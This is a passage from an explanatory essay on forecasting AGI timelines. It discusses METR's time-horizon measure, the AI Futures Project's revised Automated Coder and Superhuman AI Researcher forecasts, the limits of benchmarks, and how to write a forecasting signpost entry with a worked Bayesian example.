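| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

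Superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that expecting their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have worked well.

He gave two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also misread benchmark scores. He now thinks that at the low end of a test, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will see almost no progress until the score rises sharply.

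AI Forecast Ledger's results appear to contradict Todd's. By August 2026 the site had settled five famous predictions, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. But the site collects famous predictions, which are rarely moderate, while Todd scored the numerical forecasts that panels of forecasters gave on fixed questions. Both results can be true if most people underestimated AI progress and the most prominent optimists overestimated it.

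He also found that forecasters had been right to expect little effect on employment or total economic output by now. This exception matters to anyone predicting when transformative AI will arrive, because transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world.

### Which items fell early, and did anyone's timeline change?

AI reached the mathematics milestones earliest on every list that included them, probably in large part because a computer can check the answers. But easy checking doesn't guarantee early success. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, where a computer also checks the answers, rose more slowly in 2025 than forecasters expected.

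The items that lagged required AI to deal for long periods with other people or the physical world, with few chances to retry. Weddings and medicine are examples, as was driving for most of the years since Etzioni wrote. Forecasters mostly expected these items to lag. Cotra, for example, gave the wedding only a 20% chance. They were much worse at judging how soon AI would achieve the early items.

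The disputed items have different faults. AI Impacts asked what laboratories could do if they chose, which nobody can observe. Anthony added conditions that had little to do with how general a system is. Cotra asked for a paper when she was mainly interested in a proof. Each forecaster's wording was reasonable, but AI then developed unevenly and met one part of it long before the rest. People in 2020 could hardly have guessed that a system might prove new theorems and still write a poor paper about them.

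When AI passed a single item on a list, people seldom changed their timelines by an amount they had stated in advance. Christiano is the clearest exception, since he had at least written down how far an Olympiad gold medal might move his timeline. The *AI 2027* forecasters did change their dates, but they relied on rates of progress across many measures. Within months of the first grading, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and the AI Futures Project attributed the change partly to new measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

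## How should a list be written, and when is a continuous measure better?

A forecaster who waits for a single event may go years without much news. A continuous measure is a quantity that researchers track over time, such as the length of task an AI can complete. It gives the forecaster a new value every few months to compare with what they expected. The AI Futures Project based its 2026 timelines mainly on such measures and revised the timelines three times in eight months, partly because nobody knows what value of any measure corresponds to AGI.

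### METR's time horizon

The best-known continuous measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. The researchers collected 170 tasks, nearly all in software and research. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out a certain kind of file by its name, and the longest took many hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes:

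chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the AI's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, so on this curve it would complete 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks.

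GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a horizon of two seconds. The longest horizon then doubled every 207 days until early 2025, though o3 lay above that trend, which suggested that progress had sped up. By 2026 some forecasters put the doubling time at about four months.

People often misread these numbers. An eight-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

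The people who set the times were also new to the work. On problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. By that ratio, a task at an eight-hour horizon might take an insider half an hour to an hour and a half.

### Turning a trend into a date

If a quantity grows exponentially, a forecaster needs three numbers to get a date from it:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(required value / present value).

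A working month is 167 hours, which is 91 times o3's horizon, or 6.5 doublings. Those doublings would take 3.7 years at 207 days each, ending in late 2028, or a little over two years at four months each, ending in the middle of 2027. Two forecasters who accept the same measurements and target can therefore differ by about a year and a half because they assume different doubling times.

The AI Futures Project used the time horizon in this way to predict when there would be an Automated Coder, its term for AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model was more complicated than the formula because it allowed for AI speeding up its own development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous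 model had.

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates the other way. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR released new measurements. He had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one. Dividing the target by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. He lowered the target because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because of the trend.

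### From time horizon to uplift

By August the group had lost confidence in the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how much the trend would speed up.

They preferred to track coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The calculation is

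5 months × log₂(19 / 1) = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The target is easier to guess than a time horizon, because a company that no longer needs human engineers must be producing software much faster than one that does.

The present value is much harder to pin down. A METR study had found that AI sped up programmers by between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought these figures too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, in an internal survey, reported an average of about 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the date depends heavily on which figure a forecaster believes:

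| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The group also made a forecast from revenue. AI companies' revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of general AI ability, so the group extended that relationship to a level of revenue it expected an Automated Coder to bring. It then combined the three methods in its full model, giving uplift the most weight.

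Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on the time horizon, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the uncertain numbers for all three, which makes the agreement less reassuring. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm" their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers. The next table gives the median dates for an Automated Coder.

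| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The ranges around these medians are very wide. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. He had set his median later than the model's partly to allow for mistakes in the model, as he had with its predecessor.

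### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later the group revised its forecasts again, mainly because of one report. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8.

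None of their models had predicted this. Even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 below 4%. Until then, Kokotajlo had given an even chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. This milestone is more demanding than an Automated Coder, because it requires that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

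One of their methods applied Bayes' rule through simulation. They took the futures their old model had generated, kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and looked at what happened next. In half of these, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, which implies slower growth, the dates moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

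When a result rules out nearly all of a model's futures, the ones left are in its extreme tail, where forecasters have least reason to trust it. A result that had less than a 4% chance may mean that the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. The measurement may also have been wrong. If Anthropic's progress was only 1.3 times its historical rate, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, then AI multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.2.

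Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted that something had sped up but gave two reasons for caution. Anthropic may have been running more experiments because it had more computing power, in which case AI deserves less of the credit. And METR's report is about AI automating AI research, whereas most people with long timelines doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that beats experts in every field. They think AI companies may lack the data for fields outside AI research, and the report has no evidence on that. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who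 writes weekly summaries of AI news, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thought many people were now changing their views months later than they should have, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the speed-up.

### How well do people predict continuous measures?

Ajeya Cotra made an unusually clear forecast of the time horizon in January 2026, when the longest on record was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. Measured in doublings, METR's estimate was already more than halfway from January's record to her year-end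 median. But the estimate was so imprecise that the true figure could have been barely above five hours, so it was weak evidence that her median was too low.

Nearly all of Cotra's forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were too high, while Todd's for the end of 2026 were far too low. But a large error in a growing quantity can be a small error in time. A forecast horizon of 12 hours when the true figure is 24 is wrong by a factor of two, but if the horizon doubles every four months, the forecast is only four months behind. Coulom and Bostrom, who forecast a single event, were wrong by about eight years, and there was no interim result large enough to reveal the error until AlphaGo was finished.

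This advantage applies to predicting the measure but not to predicting AGI. Predicting AGI also requires knowing the target value, which practice at forecasting time horizons won't reveal.

### Where continuous measures fail

A test stops measuring progress when AI can do nearly everything in it. METR had few tasks longer than a day, and for many of the long ones it had only an estimate of how long people would take. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, a gap of 3.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, even a forecaster who knew the trend perfectly would be uncertain about AI's position on it by more than a year. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

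METR can write harder tasks, but a new set may give different values for the same model. When METR introduced a larger set in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. Longer horizons also take longer to measure, because somebody has to time people on tasks that take them days or weeks.

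Different measures of the same ability can differ by a factor of more than 100. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's tasks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the METR-based time horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times Google's. For the best model of September 2026, Naam put the METR-based horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

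Part of this gap may arise because some of the tasks people give AI at work are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one request in ten were impossible, an AI would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would shorten its horizon a great deal. But METR's own results also suggest that AI does worse on untidy work. Kwa and colleagues found lower success on tasks without clear feedback, although performance on those tasks was improving at a similar rate. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

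At the opposite extreme, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it forecast hours or days. Careful people could therefore put AI's horizon in the same year at minutes, a day or several years, depending on the tasks and the required reliability. Anyone who says that AGI will arrive when the horizon reaches one year has to specify both.

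### What an event still does better

People can agree that an event has happened without agreeing on a model of AI progress. Fan Hui lost to AlphaGo, and anyone could replay the games. By contrast, the report on Anthropic's acceleration moved several forecasts by a year or more, although the public couldn't see its most important evidence.

An event is also more convenient for triggering a decision. Anthropic tried to get this benefit from a continuous measure by setting a threshold in advance. Its safety policy of July 2026 defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with automation by AI as a plausible cause. In early November, the company wrote in a document for its sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded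 from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Although the threshold was public and precise, informed people couldn't agree on whether it had been passed, because the underlying quantity is hard to measure.

Some tasks, such as organising a wedding, have no good unit of measurement, but people can still tell whether an AI has done them. Such tasks can also reveal problems that a continuous measure leaves out. AI's time horizon in software rose throughout 2026 while Cotra's wedding item stayed far from done, and someone who watched only the time horizon could have missed that.

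Continuous measures are therefore better for following progress in a direction people already understand, as long as the test has hard tasks left, while events are better for checking whether that progress extends to other kinds of work. A forecaster can use both, and the events are most useful if they cover abilities that the measures don't.

### Choosing events by what depends on them

*Artificial Canaries*, by Cremer and Whittlestone, describes a method for finding events that come early and affect many other developments. Forecasters first choose the development they want warning of, then ask experts from several fields which abilities AI still lacks for it. The experts together draw a map of these abilities, with an arrow from one to another wherever progress in the first would make progress in the second likely. Abilities with many outgoing arrows are candidate signposts.

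Suppose experts draw arrows from "remembers what it learns on the job" to managing a project, tutoring a student for a year and running a laboratory. They draw one arrow, to household work, from "handles objects it has not seen before", and none from "wins at chess". Memory is then the best signpost of the three, because an AI that acquired it would probably soon acquire several other abilities.

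Mapping how abilities depend on each other makes experts state beliefs they usually leave unstated. Hofstadter thought that champion chess depended on general intelligence, and the designers of the Winograd test thought that a high score depended on common sense. On a map, each belief would have been an arrow that other people could question before a program succeeded. The map can still be wrong, because its accuracy depends on how well the experts understand these dependencies, and they may all make the same mistake.

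A well-connected ability can still be weak evidence about timing. If every route to AGI passes through it, it will appear before AGI whether AGI is five years away or fifty. Forecasters still have to estimate how much more likely it is to appear by a given date if AGI is near than if it is far off, which they can't read from the arrows. They can use the map to find candidates, then drop those with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

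### Writing one entry

A usable entry has to settle in advance what people would otherwise argue about afterwards. It states what must happen and who decides whether it has. It limits the methods and resources, so that a narrow solution or one that took an enormous budget doesn't count. It gives the probability of the event by certain dates under a short and a long timeline, and the forecast the writer will adopt in each case. It also has an expiry date, because otherwise a sign's failure to appear could never count against a short timeline.

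The following invented entry concerns a program that learns an unfamiliar video game in the time a person would take.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | One AI system plays five commercial video games released after its training ended. With at most ten hours of play per game, it equals or beats the median result of 30 adult beginners who also had ten hours, in at least four of the five. |
| Judge | A university group with no stake in an AI company or in the forecast. It draws the games by lot, tests the leading public systems every six months and publishes recordings. |
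| Method | The system gets only the picture and sound, and uses the same controls as a person. People may not write software or instructions for a particular game. The system has no access to guides, source code or the internet. |
| Resources | Hours played by parallel copies are added together. Computing costs no more than $2,000 per game. The game may pause while the system thinks. |
| Expiry | 31 December 2028. |

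The rule on release dates keeps the system from having read advice about the games, as models had probably done with Pokémon. Adding up the hours played by parallel copies excludes the approach of AlphaGo Zero, which played millions of games. The entry allows pauses because it is about learning, so a system that thinks slowly but learns from few hours of play should pass. The judge tests systems on a schedule because companies may never attempt the task themselves. Metaculus's question about Montezuma's Revenge had this problem and came to depend on whether anyone would run the test. If the judge's funding ends and nobody runs the tests, the entry is void and the forecast doesn't change.

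The forecaster now needs numbers. Say that a short timeline means AGI by the end of 2030 and a long one means any later date, and that the forecaster gives each 50%. GPT-6 Astra's quick learning in unfamiliar puzzle games makes an early pass plausible, while the poor results in Slay the Spire 2 are a reason for doubt. The forecaster might write:

| Outcome | Chance if timeline is short | Chance if timeline is long | Likelihood ratio | New forecast for AGI by the end of 2030 |
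|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by 30 June 2027 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.33 | 70% |
| Passed between then and expiry | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.29 | 56% |
| Tested but not passed by expiry | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 29% |

The chances in each column add up to 1, so the table covers every outcome except a void entry. The forecaster gives the three outcomes probabilities of 25%, 40% and 35%. Weighted by these probabilities, the three new forecasts average back to 50%, as they should.

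The forecast should also change while the forecaster waits. The chance that no system passes by the end of June 2027 is 0.65 on a short timeline and 0.85 on a long one, so if none has passed by then, the forecast drops from 50% to 43%. A pass in 2028 would then raise it to 56%. Someone who skipped the 2027 update and multiplied the original 50% odds by the ratio for late passes would also reach 56%, but for more than a year they would have reported 50% when they had reason to say 43%.

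These revisions assume that nothing else has happened. If the same model has just passed another entry about fast learning, the forecast already reflects much of what this test would show, and the forecaster should rewrite the chances before running it. The forecaster should also keep the old version and date the new one, so that readers can see whether the change came before the result. Publishing the entry could lead a company to work on this task in particular, though the judge's random choice of new games makes that harder to do with a narrow method.

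The judge should record how many hours each system needed to reach the human median, as well as whether it passed. A system that takes 12 hours and one that takes 2,000 both fail, but a forecaster would want to know the difference. After a few rounds of testing, the hours would form a trend that could be compared with the ten-hour target set by the human comparison group.
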